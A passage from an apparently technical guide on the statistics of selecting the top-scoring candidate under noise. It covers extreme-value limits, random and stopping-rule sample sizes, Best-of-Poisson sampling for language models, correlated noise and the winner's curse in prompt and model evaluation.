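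The calculation also gives the spread. The Gumbel law has a standard deviation of π/√6, about 1.28, and the scale for the normal maximum is 1/aₙ, so the maximum has a standard deviation of about π/(aₙ√6). For large n, aₙ is close to √(2 ln n), which gives the π/√(12 ln n) quoted above.

Even when the limit is Gumbel, the top score may or may not concentrate absolutely, because the scale bₙ can shrink, stay fixed or grow. Sabhapandit works out the case in which a score exceeds x with probability close to exp(−x^δ), where δ controls how fast the tail falls. The centre is then about (ln n)^(1/δ) and the scale about (1/δ)(ln n)^(1/δ − 1). The scale shrinks if δ is above 1, as with normal noise, stays fixed if δ = 1, the exponential case, and grows if δ is below 1. Statisticians call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than an exponential tail, as it does when δ is below 1. Lognormal and power-law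 tails are also heavy. The ratio of scale to centre is about 1/(δ ln n), so the top score concentrates in the relative sense for every δ in this family, but only at a logarithmic pace.

### How fast the normal maximum settles

Kartsioukas, Gao and Stoev (2019), in *On the rate of concentration of maxima in Gaussian arrays*, ask how quickly the ratio approaches 1 for normal scores. By the Gumbel limit, the top score behaves like aₙ + ζ/aₙ, where ζ follows the Gumbel law. Dividing by aₙ gives

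maximum/aₙ − 1 ≈ ζ/aₙ².

Since aₙ² is close to 2 ln n, the relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n, so a searcher has to square the number of candidates to halve it. Kartsioukas and colleagues show that 1/ln n is the best possible rate for independent scores.

This rate depends on the choice of aₙ. If √(2 ln n), the shortcut from the previous section, takes its place, the error shrinks only like (ln ln n)/ln n. A corrected centre,

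√(2 ln n) × (1 − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(4 ln n)),

restores the faster rate. For 1,000 candidates it gives 3.12, close to the exact level of 3.09, while √(2 ln n) is 3.72.

Kartsioukas and colleagues describe the slower rate as only slightly worse than the best, which is fair for showing that the ratio tends to 1. The difference is more serious for judging a winner, because the error then has to be compared with the spread of the top score. As n grows, the shortcut √(2 ln n) becomes more accurate in percentage terms but a worse description of a typical top score. At n = 1,000, it is 1.35 of the top score's standard deviations above the average top score, and only about 10% of searches exceed it. At a million candidates, it is nearly 1.6 standard deviations too high, and about 7% of searches exceed it.

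General-purpose theorems give only loose bounds on the spread of the maximum. The standard inequality for functions of normal variables guarantees only that the variance of the maximum is at most σ². Boucheron and Thomas prove a bound of the right order, 1/ln n, for independent normal scores, but its constants are so large that it improves on σ² only above about 2.4 million candidates. For a real search, calculating the quartiles from F(x)ⁿ, as in the table of five kinds of noise, works better.

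### The winner's lead

Boucheron and Thomas also prove a more useful inequality, which holds for independent noise of any shape with finite variance:

variance of the top score ≤ average of (winner's score − runner-up's score)².

The proof measures how far the maximum falls when each candidate is removed on its own. Removing the winner lowers the maximum to the runner-up's score, and removing anyone else changes nothing. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of the maximum is at most the average sum of the squared falls, which here is the average squared gap between the winner and the runner-up. In the Gumbel case, this bound exceeds the true variance by only about 22% in large searches.

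If the average squared lead of the top score over the second tends to 0 as n grows, the top score concentrates absolutely. Under normal noise, the average lead is 0.54σ for ten candidates, 0.29σ for 1,000 and 0.20σ for a million. Under exponential noise with standard deviation 1, it is exactly 1 at every n, because the top score exceeds the second by 1 on average, however high the second is. Under lognormal and power-law noise, the average lead grows with n.

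For heavy tails, the ratio between the top two scores is more revealing than the difference. *Outliers, the Law of Large Numbers, Index of Stability and Heavy Tails* (2016) gives the probability that the runner-up reaches at most a fraction c of the winner's score, for positive scores with density f:

n ∫ F(cy)ⁿ⁻¹ f(y) dy.

For a power law with exponent α, the probability that the runner-up scores less than a fraction c of the winner's score is cᵅ. With exponent 2, the winner therefore scores more than twice as much as the runner-up in a quarter of searches, however many candidates there are. With lognormal noise, this happens in 29% of searches with ten candidates, about 9% with 1,000 and 3% with a million. The two distributions differ clearly in large searches, but with ten candidates such a lead is slightly more common under the lognormal, even though only the lognormal maximum concentrates.

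How strongly a large lead suggests that the winner is better depends on the tail of the noise distribution. *Extreme value statistics of strongly correlated systems* (2019) gives the exact distribution of the gap between successive top scores. For 20 equally good candidates with normal noise, a lead above about 1.28σ occurs 5% of the time. In the earlier example of 20 prompt variants tested on 100 questions each, that is nearly 6 points. If the noise were exponential with the same standard deviation, a lead that large would occur 28% of the time.

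### Why a few scores cannot reveal the tail

It would be convenient to look at the scores and read off which kind of noise produced them. Chang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Point Estimator of the Power of Moments*, propose a very simple method. If the tail is a power law, the largest of n scores is roughly n^(1/α), so an estimate of the exponent is

ln n/ln(largest absolute score).

Under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the true exponent, or grows without limit if the noise's tail falls faster than any power law. Convergence is slow for anyone with a few hundred scores, although Chang and colleagues consider its speed very good. When the true exponent is 2, the chance of being off by 0.5 or more falls roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving that chance takes about eight times as many scores.

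The method also doesn't reliably distinguish the two heavy-tailed cases in the table. With 100 scores, the median estimate is 1.85 for the power law of exponent 2 and 1.87 for the lognormal, although the lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law. Even with a million scores, the lognormal estimate rises only to about 2.9, while the power-law estimate is 1.95.

More careful tests need assumptions about the tail beyond the observed samples. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) gives a test with finite-sample guarantees. The test uses the hazard rate, which is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. A distribution counts as light-tailed if its hazard rate never decreases. The number of samples required depends on how smooth the distribution is, and the guarantee covers only heavy tails that differ from light ones by a specified margin.

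Some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the noise is standard normal except in one score out of every 10,000, where it is ten times as large. A sample of 100 noise readings will include none of these exceptions 99% of the time, and they raise the overall standard deviation by only half a percent. But a million candidates will include about 100 exceptions, and the highest of them will reach about 25, where normal noise alone would give 4.9. Predicting the top of n scores requires knowing about errors that occur once in n readings, and learning about them from data alone takes considerably more than n readings.

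Another check is to split noise readings into groups of different sizes and compare the average lead. With 1,000 normal readings, it should be about 0.54σ in groups of ten and 0.36σ in groups of 100. But there are only ten groups of 100, so their average lead has a standard error of about 0.1σ, and the fall could easily be missed. The check is better at detecting a lead that grows sharply with group size, and such growth is a reason to distrust any formula based on normal noise.

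How the scores were made is often a better guide to the tail of the noise than the scores themselves. An accuracy averaged over many test questions has nearly normal noise over the range that matters. An estimate that multiplies several uncertain factors, as many estimates of a charity's benefit do, tends to have lognormal errors. Dividing by something that might be close to zero can produce a power-law tail. What each tail implies about the winner's true value also depends on how the true values are spread.

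### A steady top score can hide an unsteady winner

With normally distributed noise, the top score concentrates, even though the winner can vary from one draw of the noise to the next. If every score changes by at most 0.1, the highest score also changes by at most 0.1, but a different candidate may win. *Subgaussian Tail Bounds via Stability Arguments* (2017) describes the choice of the top candidate as "extremely unstable" for this reason.

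Chatterjee (2008), in *Chaos, Concentration, and Multiple Valleys*, proved that for normal scores the two facts are tied together. Imagine replacing part of each candidate's noise with fresh noise, so that its new noise has the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with its old noise. For a test score that averages over questions, ρ is roughly the share of the questions that stay the same. Chatterjee's formula allows for correlated scores, but for independent ones it takes a simple form:

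variance of the top score/σ² = chance that the same candidate wins again, averaged over all ρ from 0 to 1.

The variance of the top score is small only if the winner usually changes. With equally good candidates, the average chance that the same one wins again is 28% for 20 candidates, 12% for 1,000 and 6% for a million.

Chatterjee also shows that, for a given ρ, the chance that the same candidate wins again is at most the variance of the top score divided by σ²(1 − ρ). With 1,000 equally good candidates and half the questions replaced, that chance is at most a quarter. The bound is looser for smaller changes, and when only a tenth of the questions are replaced, it gives no information unless there are at least several thousand candidates. A direct numerical calculation for 1,000 candidates shows that replacing a tenth of the questions would change the winner about two times in three. The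 top score would typically move by only about a third of σ.

The reason is that several candidates usually score close to the winner. Among 1,000 equally good candidates with normal noise, between three and four others on average score within half a σ of the winner, and among a million about nine do. A small change in the noise can put any of them ahead. Chatterjee shows that for correlated normal scores, too, a maximum with unusually small variance always goes with an unstable winner. If no two scores are negatively correlated, there must also be many candidates close to the top whose scores are nearly uncorrelated.

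With power-law noise, unlike normal noise, the winning score is unpredictable, but small changes to the scores seldom change which candidate wins. At exponent 2, the runner-up comes within 5% of the winner's score in only about 10% of searches, compared with about 40% for 1,000 normal scores.

Concentration makes the error in the top score more predictable but not smaller, so it doesn't make the score more trustworthy. With 1,000 equally good candidates and normal noise, the chance that the winner's score is inflated by less than 2σ is about one in ten billion.

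This can mislead a team that repeats its whole search with fresh noise and mistakes a nearly identical top score for a successful replication. Noise alone would produce that agreement. The team should check whether the same candidate won both times. If all 1,000 candidates were equally good, the chance of the same one winning again would be only 1 in 1,000.

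## Allowing for a random or unknown number of candidates

The formulas so far assume that n, the number of candidates, is known and fixed in advance, but in many searches it isn't. Abd Elgawad, Elsawah and colleagues (2017) point out in *Asymptotic generalized bivariate extreme with random index* that researchers in biology, agriculture and quality control almost always lose some observations, so their sample size is random. Similarly, some of an engineer's test runs may crash, a foundation assesses however many charities apply that year, and a researcher may stop at the first score that looks good enough.

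Let N ≥ 1 be the number of candidates the searcher scores. The effect of a random N depends mainly on whether the scores influence N.

### A count that does not depend on the scores

Suppose first that N is independent of the scores. If N happens to equal n, the highest score is at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, as before. Averaging over the possible counts gives

P(highest score ≤ x) = E[F(x)ᴺ].

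Rauhut (1996), in *Iterated Probability Distributions and Extremes with Random Sample Size*, motivates this formula with reinsurance. A reinsurer that covers the largest claims has to set its premium before knowing how many claims there will be. Differentiating the formula gives the density of the top score, f(x) E[N F(x)ᴺ⁻¹]. Hao and Godbole (2014), in *Distribution of the Maximum and Minimum of a Random Number*, work out this density for many combinations of score and count distributions. They suggest applying it to the strongest earthquake in a region in a year, among other uses.

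A random count does not remove the winner's curse. For any fixed n, the winner's average inflation is zero or more. The average inflation under a random count is a weighted average of these values, so it is positive if any possible n gives positive inflation. With normal noise and equally good candidates, the average inflation under a random count equals E[κ_N]σ.

### Why a varying count lowers the average top score

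One more candidate raises the maximum past a level x exactly when the first n scores are all below x and the new one is above it. Adding this up over all levels gives the increase in the average top score:

∫ F(x)ⁿ (1 − F(x)) dx.

Each new candidate raises the average top score by less than the one before, because F(x)ⁿ shrinks as n grows. For normal noise, the second candidate adds 0.56σ, the third 0.28σ and the fourth 0.18σ. When the number of candidates N is random, extra candidates therefore raise the top score by less than missing candidates lower it, and the average is lower than if N were fixed at its mean. For example, if N is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the top score among equally good candidates averages 2.45σ, compared with 2.51σ when N is always 100.

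When the number of candidates N varies around a fixed mean, the whole distribution of the top score shifts down, as well as its average. The probability that the maximum stays below x is the average of F(x)ᴺ, and variation in N raises this average because F(x)ⁿ is a convex function of n. Buhai (2026), in *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes*, proves the corresponding result for large searches. He also shows that the difference disappears at very high levels, where the chance of a score above x is close to E[N](1 − F(x)), which depends on N only through its mean.

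A random count usually makes the top score more variable too. The variance of the maximum is the average variance at a given count plus the variance of κ_N σ across counts. If the count is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the standard deviation is 0.48σ, compared with 0.43σ for a fixed count of 100. A random count may not increase the variance when the noise has a heavy tail and most searches have very few candidates.

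These effects are negligible when the count varies by only a few percent. Suppose an engineer starts 1,000 runs and each has a 10% chance of crashing, whatever its score would have been. The number of surviving runs has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 9.5, and the average top score is within 0.0001σ of κ₉₀₀σ. *On tail behaviour of k-th upper order statistics* (Ravi and Manohar, 2015) proves that a Poisson count with a large mean leads to the same limit law as a fixed count. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so in large searches the count varies little relative to its size.

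### A search that could end after any candidate

A geometric count varies much more. Suppose that after each candidate the search has the same probability, 1/n, of ending for reasons unrelated to the scores, such as a budget cut. The average count is then n, but many searches are much shorter or longer. Summing the geometric series gives

P(highest score ≤ x) = F(x)/(F(x) + n(1 − F(x))).

The odds that the highest score is at most x are the odds that a single score is at most x, divided by n.

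With exponential noise of mean 1, a score exceeds ln n + z with probability e⁻ᶻ/n. Putting this into the formula and letting n grow gives

P(highest score − ln n ≤ z) → 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This is the logistic distribution, while a fixed count gives the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e⁻ᶻ). Replacing the fixed count with a random one lowers the mean from 0.58 to 0 and raises the standard deviation from 1.28 to 1.81. For a finite average count n, the exact mean of the top score is n ln n/(n − 1), which is 4.65 at n = 100, compared with 5.19 for a fixed count of 100.

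The logistic distribution plays the same role for geometric counts as the Gumbel distribution does for fixed counts. If each score follows a logistic distribution, dividing the odds by n shifts the distribution up by ln n without changing its shape. Rauhut derives the known result that only the logistic distribution and two transformations of it keep their shape in this way.

The odds rule also works for normal noise. With a geometric count averaging 100 candidates, the middle half of top scores runs from 1.89σ to 2.71σ, compared with 2.20σ to 2.76σ for exactly 100 candidates. Most of the change is at the lower end, because some searches end early. The chance of a top score above 4σ is 0.32% in both cases.

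### Best-of-Poisson sampling

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n sampling for language models in which the number of answers is random. The method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and generates one more answer than that, so that there is always at least one.

They put the scores on a percentile scale, so that a score of 0.9 means that 90% of the model's answers to that request would score lower. This does not change which answer wins, and it makes the scores uniform between 0 and 1. The guaranteed answer is at most x with probability x. The others are all at most x with probability e^(−μ(1−x)), because the number of them above x has a Poisson distribution with mean μ(1 − x). Multiplying the two probabilities and differentiating gives the winner's density:

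(1 + μx) e^(−μ(1−x)).

Under Best-of-Poisson, the winner's mean percentile is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ². With μ = 9, which means ten answers on average, this is 0.901, compared with 10/11, or 0.909, for a fixed ten. Best-of-Poisson needs about 10.9 answers on average to match the fixed ten.

Khalaf and colleagues accept this loss because they also care about how far selection moves the output away from the model's usual behaviour. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if selection leaves the distribution of answers unchanged and grows as the distribution moves further from the original. For any given average score, the smallest divergence comes from a density proportional to e^(λx), where λ sets how strongly high scores are favoured. Nobody can sample from this density exactly with a language model, because computing the probabilities would require summing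 over every possible continuation of the text. The Best-of-Poisson density is e^(μx) times a factor that changes more slowly, so it is close to the optimal density. Its divergence is never more than 0.007 above the minimum for the same average score.

Ordinary best-of-ten is already close to the minimum, however. Its divergence is 1.403, which is about 0.005 above the smallest possible value for its average score. Best-of-Poisson with μ = 9 is only about 0.0001 above its own minimum. This is a real improvement, but a small one. A more practical advantage may be that μ can take any positive value, while n has to be a whole number, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. (Choosing μ for an imperfect reward model is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

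### When a random count destroys concentration

The geometric example is a case of a general rule. Suppose that in large searches N is roughly nX, where X is a positive random quantity, and that the maximum of a fixed n scores, once rescaled, has limit law G. If N is independent of the scores, the maximum of N scores with the same rescaling has the limit

P(rescaled maximum ≤ z) → E[G(z)ˣ], with X as the exponent.

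This is because F(x) to the power nX equals F(x)ⁿ to the power X. If X is constant, the limit keeps its usual shape. Kern's *A General Multiparameter Version of Gnedenko's Transfer Theorem* (2018) gives a short proof that covers sums and products as well as maxima. Buhai traces this line of work to Barndorff-Nielsen's *On the limit distribution of the maximum of a random number* (1964) and to Galambos. Galambos's *The distribution of the maximum of a random number of random variables* (1973) finds the same limit as for a fixed count in a model where scores within small groups may depend on each other. He applies the result to the time needed to service a large system when the number of components needing service is unknown.

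Buhai rewrites the mixture as a random shift. Under the Gumbel law, G(z)ˣ is exp(−Xe⁻ᶻ), which is the same law moved up by ln X, so a random count adds an independent ln X to the rescaled maximum. For a geometric count, X is exponential with mean 1, and ln X has the same variance as the Gumbel law, so half the variance of the top score comes from the count. Ravi and Manohar also treat a count that is equally likely to take any value in a range. The table compares these counts for exponential noise, with the same large average count in every row.

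| Count | Change in average top score | Standard deviation of top score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or Poisson | 0 | 1.28 |
| Uniform, from 1 to twice the average | −0.31 | 1.63 |
| Geometric | −0.58 | 1.81 |

For normal noise, the top score is approximately

aₙ + (ln X + ζ)/aₙ,

where ζ follows the Gumbel law and aₙ is the level that one score in n exceeds. Both random terms shrink as aₙ grows, so the maximum still concentrates in the absolute sense even with a geometric count. Lognormal noise likewise keeps its relative concentration. Power-law noise has none to lose, and the count multiplies its maximum by X^(1/α), where α is the exponent.

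The count has to vary much more than this to destroy concentration. For normal noise, relative concentration holds only if ln N/ln n tends to 1, and absolute concentration only if the gap between ln N and ln n becomes small compared with √(ln n). Both kinds of concentration fail if the count is equally likely to be n or n². With n = 1,000, the top score would average 3.24σ in half the searches and 4.86σ in the other half. Both also fail if there is a fixed chance of a very short search. If one search in ten loses its funding after five candidates, the top scores in those searches will average only 1.16σ, however large the other searches become.

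### Letting the scores decide when to stop

Suppose a researcher tests one candidate after another, all of them worth 0, and keeps the first whose score is above 2σ. A single normal draw exceeds 2σ with probability 0.0228, so the search takes 44 draws on average. Half of these searches finish within about 30 draws, and one in twenty takes more than 130. The winning score averages

φ(2)/(1 − Φ(2)) = 2.37,

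in units of σ, and all of it is noise. The best of a fixed 44 candidates would average 2.20σ.

The number of draws here is geometric, as in the search that ends at random. If a geometric count averaging 44 were independent of the scores, the winner would average only 1.93σ. The distribution of the count is therefore not enough to calculate the winner's inflation. The mixture limit can still hold under some dependence, and Ravi and Manohar state a version that does not assume independence. But their version requires N/n to converge in probability to X, which does not happen when the draw that ends the search is also the winner.

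The winner's average inflation does not depend on how many draws it took to find it. A score that crosses the line is 2.37σ too high on average, whether it comes on the third draw or the three-hundredth. Treating a winner found on the third draw as the best of three would suggest an inflation of only 0.85σ.

A stopping rule cannot increase the inflation without limit, however. Whatever the rule, the largest noise draw is at most 2σ plus the sum of all the amounts by which individual draws exceed 2σ. Each draw contributes 0.0085σ to that sum on average, counting zero for draws below 2σ. By a result called Wald's lemma, the average sum is the average number of draws times this figure, provided that the rule does not look ahead. With 44 draws on average, that gives

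2 + 44 × 0.0085 = 2.37.

Keeping the first draw above 2σ reaches this limit, so no other rule with the same average number of draws produces more inflation. For averages of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws, the limits are 1.75σ, 2.67σ and 3.37σ, compared with 1.54σ, 2.51σ and 3.24σ for fixed counts. With normal noise, choosing when to stop adds at most about 0.1σ to 0.2σ, and the number of draws matters much more.

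Sometimes the draw that ends the search is excluded from the maximum. Hao and Godbole model a device that carries a series of random loads until one breaks it, and study the largest load it survives. Suppose the loads are uniform between 0 and 1, and any load above 0.9 breaks the device. If the device survives the first load, it survives ten on average, and the largest of these averages 0.744. By comparison, the maximum would average 0.909 for a fixed ten loads and 0.827 for an independent geometric number of loads with mean ten. If the breaking load counted as the winner, the average would be 0.95.

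When the scores affect the count, average inflation can be negative. Suppose a researcher's first candidate is worth 0 and the second is worth 10σ. If the first scores below 0, the researcher stops and keeps it, and its score is too low by 0.80σ on average. Otherwise the researcher tests the second, which almost always wins and has an unbiased score. Average inflation is therefore about −0.40σ. This example shows why the earlier argument needs the count to be independent of the scores.

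### Comparing the winners of unequal pools

Suppose one team tests 5 prompts and another tests 100, all equally good, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each score. The first team's best score averages 1.16σ above the true value and the second's 2.51σ, a gap of 1.34σ due to noise alone. If the true accuracy is 70% and each prompt is tested on a separate set of 100 questions, the gap is about 6 points. The second team has the higher best score 95% of the time, because each of the 105 prompts is equally likely to come top and 100 of them belong to that team. The 95% holds for any noise distribution the prompts share, provided the noise is independent and ties are negligible.

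Buhai applies the same idea to wages. In his model, all workers draw offers from the same distribution, but those with more contacts receive more offers, so their best offer tends to be higher. A worker's best offer is real money, unlike a noisy score, but an observer who inferred from it that well-connected workers get better offers on average would be making the same mistake as someone who judged the two teams by their best scores.

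If the second team reports all its scores, a fair comparison is easy. Choose 5 of its 100 prompts at random, record the best score, and average this over all possible choices. There is no need to simulate, because the r-th highest of n scores is the best of k randomly chosen ones with probability

C(n − r, k − 1)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The team's top score gets a weight of 5%, the next 4.8%, and so on down. The result estimates what the second team would have reported if it had tested only five prompts. Subtracting κₙσ from each winner would also remove the 1.34σ gap when all the prompts are equally good, but it would subtract too much if they really differ.

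### When the count is hidden

A reader often sees only the winner, for example when a company submits several models to a leaderboard and publishes one. The reader then has to guess the number of candidates, and how accurate the guess must be depends on the shape of the noise. The table gives the median top score from noise alone for the distributions in the previous section.

| Noise | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
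|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 |
| Exponential | 4.98 | 7.27 | 9.58 |
| Lognormal | 11.7 | 24.5 | 45.2 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 12.0 | 38.0 | 120 |

For normal noise, multiplying the count by c raises the top score by only about (ln c)/aₙ. A reader who guesses 1,000 when the true count is 2,000 underestimates the typical top score by about 0.2σ, and a tenfold error in the count shifts the estimate by only 0.6σ to 0.7σ in this range. For exponential noise, a tenfold error shifts it by 2.3 standard deviations at any n. For power-law noise, a tenfold error changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(1/α), which is 3.2 when α = 2. A reader who guesses 100 when the true count is 1,000 would then expect a typical top score of 12 from noise alone, when the correct figure is 38.

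A rough guess at the number of candidates is enough to estimate the likely inflation under normal noise, but not to calculate how unlikely the winning score is. The chance that noise alone produces a score at least as high as a given very high value is nearly proportional to the number of candidates, whatever the shape of the noise's tail. With normal noise, a top score of at least 3.5σ has a 2.3% chance of arising among 100 equally good candidates and a 21% chance among 1,000, so it would pass a 5% significance cutoff in the first case but not in the second.

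It can help to turn the question round and ask how many candidates noise would need. The chance that at least one score exceeds x reaches one half at about

n = 0.69/P(score > x).

With normal noise, this number is roughly 500 candidates for a score 3σ above the common true value and 22,000 for a score 4σ above it. A reader may not know whether a team tried 50 prompts or 500, but still be confident that it did not try 22,000.

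The winning score is poor evidence about the number of candidates. Even if the candidates are equally good and the reader knows the noise distribution exactly, the obvious estimate, 1/P(score > winner's score), ranges from a third of the true number to about 20 times it in 90% of searches. Buhai gives a related warning about estimating how the number of opportunities varies between people. Even with records of how many offers each person received, one can recover that variation only through a calculation that greatly magnifies small errors in the data, and he urges the same caution when only the best offers are available.

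## Allowing for related candidates and a reused test

The calculations so far mostly assume that each candidate's noise is independent of the others', but candidates often share errors. Twenty prompts tested on the same 100 questions all score too high if those questions happen to be easy. If the engineer uses the same questions to judge the next round of edits, luck from the first round also affects the second.

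### Splitting the noise into a shared and a private part

Suppose the noise is normal and every pair of candidates has the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Candidate i's noise then has the form

εᵢ = σ(√ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ),

where Z₀ and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normal draws. Z₀ is the same for every candidate, so it moves all the scores together and has no effect on which one wins. The largest noise is therefore the shared part plus the largest private part. If all the candidates are worth 0, this gives

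average top score = κₙσ√(1 − ρ)

variance of top score = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)vₙ),

where vₙ is the variance of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. The table shows the results for 100 candidates.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average top score | Standard deviation | Chance that the top score is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51σ | 0.43σ | about 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.17σ | 0.62σ | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.77σ | 0.77σ | 1% |
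| 0.75 | 1.25σ | 0.89σ | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.79σ | 0.96σ | 20% |

Correlation between candidates makes the winner's score less inflated on average but harder to predict. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 candidates has about the same average score as the best of 16 independent ones, but its standard deviation is larger than the 0.54σ for the best of 16. Replacing n with a smaller "effective" number of candidates therefore gets the average right but understates the spread.

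The correlation can be estimated from results on individual questions. Half the variance of the difference between two candidates' scores is σ²(1 − ρ), the variance of the private part. Suppose two prompts are both right 70% of the time and disagree on 21% of the questions. Each prompt's variance per question is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance of their difference is also 0.21. The private part therefore has variance 0.105, half of each prompt's total, so ρ is 0.5.

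The shared part cancels out of any comparison between candidates, so testing them all on the same questions makes it easier to tell them apart. In the earlier example of 20 prompt variants with 100 questions each, if the variants share the same questions and the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.5, the average range due to noise alone falls from 17 points to 12, and the cutoff for real differences falls from 23 to 16. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the check detects the differences about half the time instead of a quarter.

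When correlations vary from pair to pair, the formula still gives bounds. For normal noise with equal standard deviations, raising a correlation never raises the expected maximum. So if every correlation among 100 equally good candidates lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the expected maximum lies between 1.59σ and 2.10σ. Negative correlation raises the expected maximum, but many candidates cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. The lowest correlation that all pairs of 100 candidates can share is −1/99, which raises the expected maximum by only half a percent compared with independent noise.

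### Gains over a shared starting point

Subtracting the same baseline from every score also makes the gains correlated. If the starting text scores too low by luck, every edit's gain looks too large. When the starting text is related to each edit in the same way as the edits are to each other, the gains have a correlation of 0.5, whatever the correlation between the scores.

This changes the earlier estimates for SkillOpt, the program that tried 20 edits on 50 mathematics problems. The best of 20 useless edits would gain 4.5 points on average instead of 6.3. The observed gain of 6.0 points is still unremarkable, since the chance of noise alone producing a gain at least that large is more than one in four.

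It may also explain SkillOpt's surprisingly small gain of 0.8 points on HotpotQA. A correlation of 0.5 raises the probability of a result that low from below 0.01% to about 9%. If all 20 edits are exactly as good as the starting text, each of the 21 texts is equally likely to score highest, so the starting text will beat every edit one time in 21.

### When the maximum still concentrates

Under equal correlation, the top score never concentrates in the absolute sense, because the shared part has a standard deviation of σ√ρ however many candidates there are. It does concentrate in the relative sense, but around a lower level, aₙσ√(1 − ρ) instead of aₙσ, where aₙσ is the level that one independent score in n exceeds on average. It also concentrates even more slowly than in the independent case. At a correlation of 0.5, the top score's standard deviation is still about 34% of its predicted level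 with 1,000 candidates and 22% with a million.

In *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, Gao and Stoev establish how correlated normal noise can be before its maximum falls below the level for independent noise. They define uniform relative stability, which requires relative concentration in every growing subset of the candidates as well as in the whole pool. For any sequence of subsets whose size m grows without limit, the largest noise in the subset, divided by aₘσ, must tend to 1.

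The requirement covers subsets because the maximum of a whole pool may not reveal a group of closely related candidates within it. Suppose half the candidates are independent and the other half are rewordings of one prompt, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two rewordings. The maximum of the whole pool still settles near aₙσ, because halving the number of independent candidates barely lowers their maximum. But the maximum among the rewordings settles about 29% below where it would if they were independent.

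Gao and Stoev prove that uniform relative stability holds exactly when each candidate is strongly correlated with only a bounded number of others. More precisely, for every δ > 0 there must be a number N(δ) such that no candidate has a correlation above δ with more than N(δ) candidates, however large the pool becomes. Negative correlations do not count towards N(δ).

A long chain of edits can satisfy this condition. If the correlation between two edits is 0.9 raised to the number of steps between them, each edit has a correlation above 0.1 with at most 42 others, even in a chain of a million. Equally correlated candidates violate it, because each is related to all the others.

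To show that the condition is necessary, Gao and Stoev suppose that one candidate has a correlation above c with an ever larger group. Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in any large enough network, then guarantees a growing subgroup in which every pair has a correlation above c²/2. The equal-correlation formula limits the maximum of that subgroup to at most √(1 − c²/2) of the level for independent scores.

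The theorem gives little information about ordinary pool sizes. For c = 0.5, the proof needs a group of about a million candidates to guarantee a related subgroup of only ten. The condition also ensures only that the ratio tends to 1. The known conditions for the maximum to have the same Gumbel limit as it would with independent scores require the correlations to fade at a minimum speed. In a stationary sequence, for example, it is enough that the correlation at distance d, multiplied by ln d, tends to zero. For a few hundred related prompts, estimating the correlation and applying the equal-correlation formula is more useful.

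### Correlated noise and correlated true values

Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated noise reduces the winner's curse, while positively correlated true values make it worse.

Their examples of correlated noise come from business decisions. Several plans for developing an oil field may rely on the same estimate of how much oil it contains, and several strategies for a research project may share one estimate of the chance of technical success. An error in the shared estimate affects every option. In the two-candidate example from the start, where each score was one point too high or too low, the top score averaged 0.5 with independent errors. If the two errors are always the same, both scores are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the top score averages 0. In general, if the errors have correlation ρ, the top score averages (1 − ρ)/2.

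Correlation between the candidates' true values, by contrast, brings those values closer together, so noise has more influence on which candidate looks best. If every plan for the oil field is profitable when oil prices are high and unprofitable when they are low, the plans' true values differ little.

To see the size of both effects, suppose there are ten candidates, and the true values and the noise are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The next section explains how to divide the winner's advantage between true value and noise.

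| Correlation between true values | Correlation between noise | Winner's average inflation | Winner's average true value above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Shared noise improves the choice as well as the forecast, which is a good reason to score all the candidates on the same questions or under the same assumptions. But the shared error still matters to a chooser who cares about the winner's absolute value. If the oil estimate is badly wrong, even the best plan for the field may not be worth carrying out.

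### How the error builds up as a test runs

De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, work out how much each test question adds to the winner's inflation. They compare committing to the current leader before a question with choosing the leader after it. The difference between the two choices' expected scores is the question's selection premium. If the candidates are equally good, the premiums add up to the total inflation of the winner's summed score.

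On a test with right-or-wrong answers, a question has a positive premium only when at least two candidates are tied for the lead, because a single question cannot put a trailing candidate ahead. Suppose two prompts are tied for the lead, each has a true accuracy of 70%, and they disagree on 21% of questions. At least one of them answers the next question correctly with probability 0.805, so the top score rises by 0.805 on average, while each prompt's own score rises by only 0.7 on average.

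Ties become rarer as the test goes on, so the premiums shrink. For normal noise, the i-th question's premium is √i − √(i − 1) times the first question's. The tenth question adds 16% as much as the first, and the 26th less than 10%. The premiums from the first quarter of a test therefore add up to half of the total inflation. In general, a fraction α of the test produces a fraction √α of the inflation. This rule does not depend on the number of candidates or the correlation between them. De la Pena and colleagues show that it also holds approximately in long tests when the noise is not normal.

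This does not mean that the later questions are unnecessary. The rule describes the total number of excess correct answers, and accuracy divides that number by the length of the test. For 20 equally good prompts with a true accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.5, the calculation gives:

| Questions | Excess correct answers for the winner | Inflation of its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 | 12.1 points |
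| 100 | 6.1 | 6.1 points |
| 400 | 12.1 | 3.0 points |

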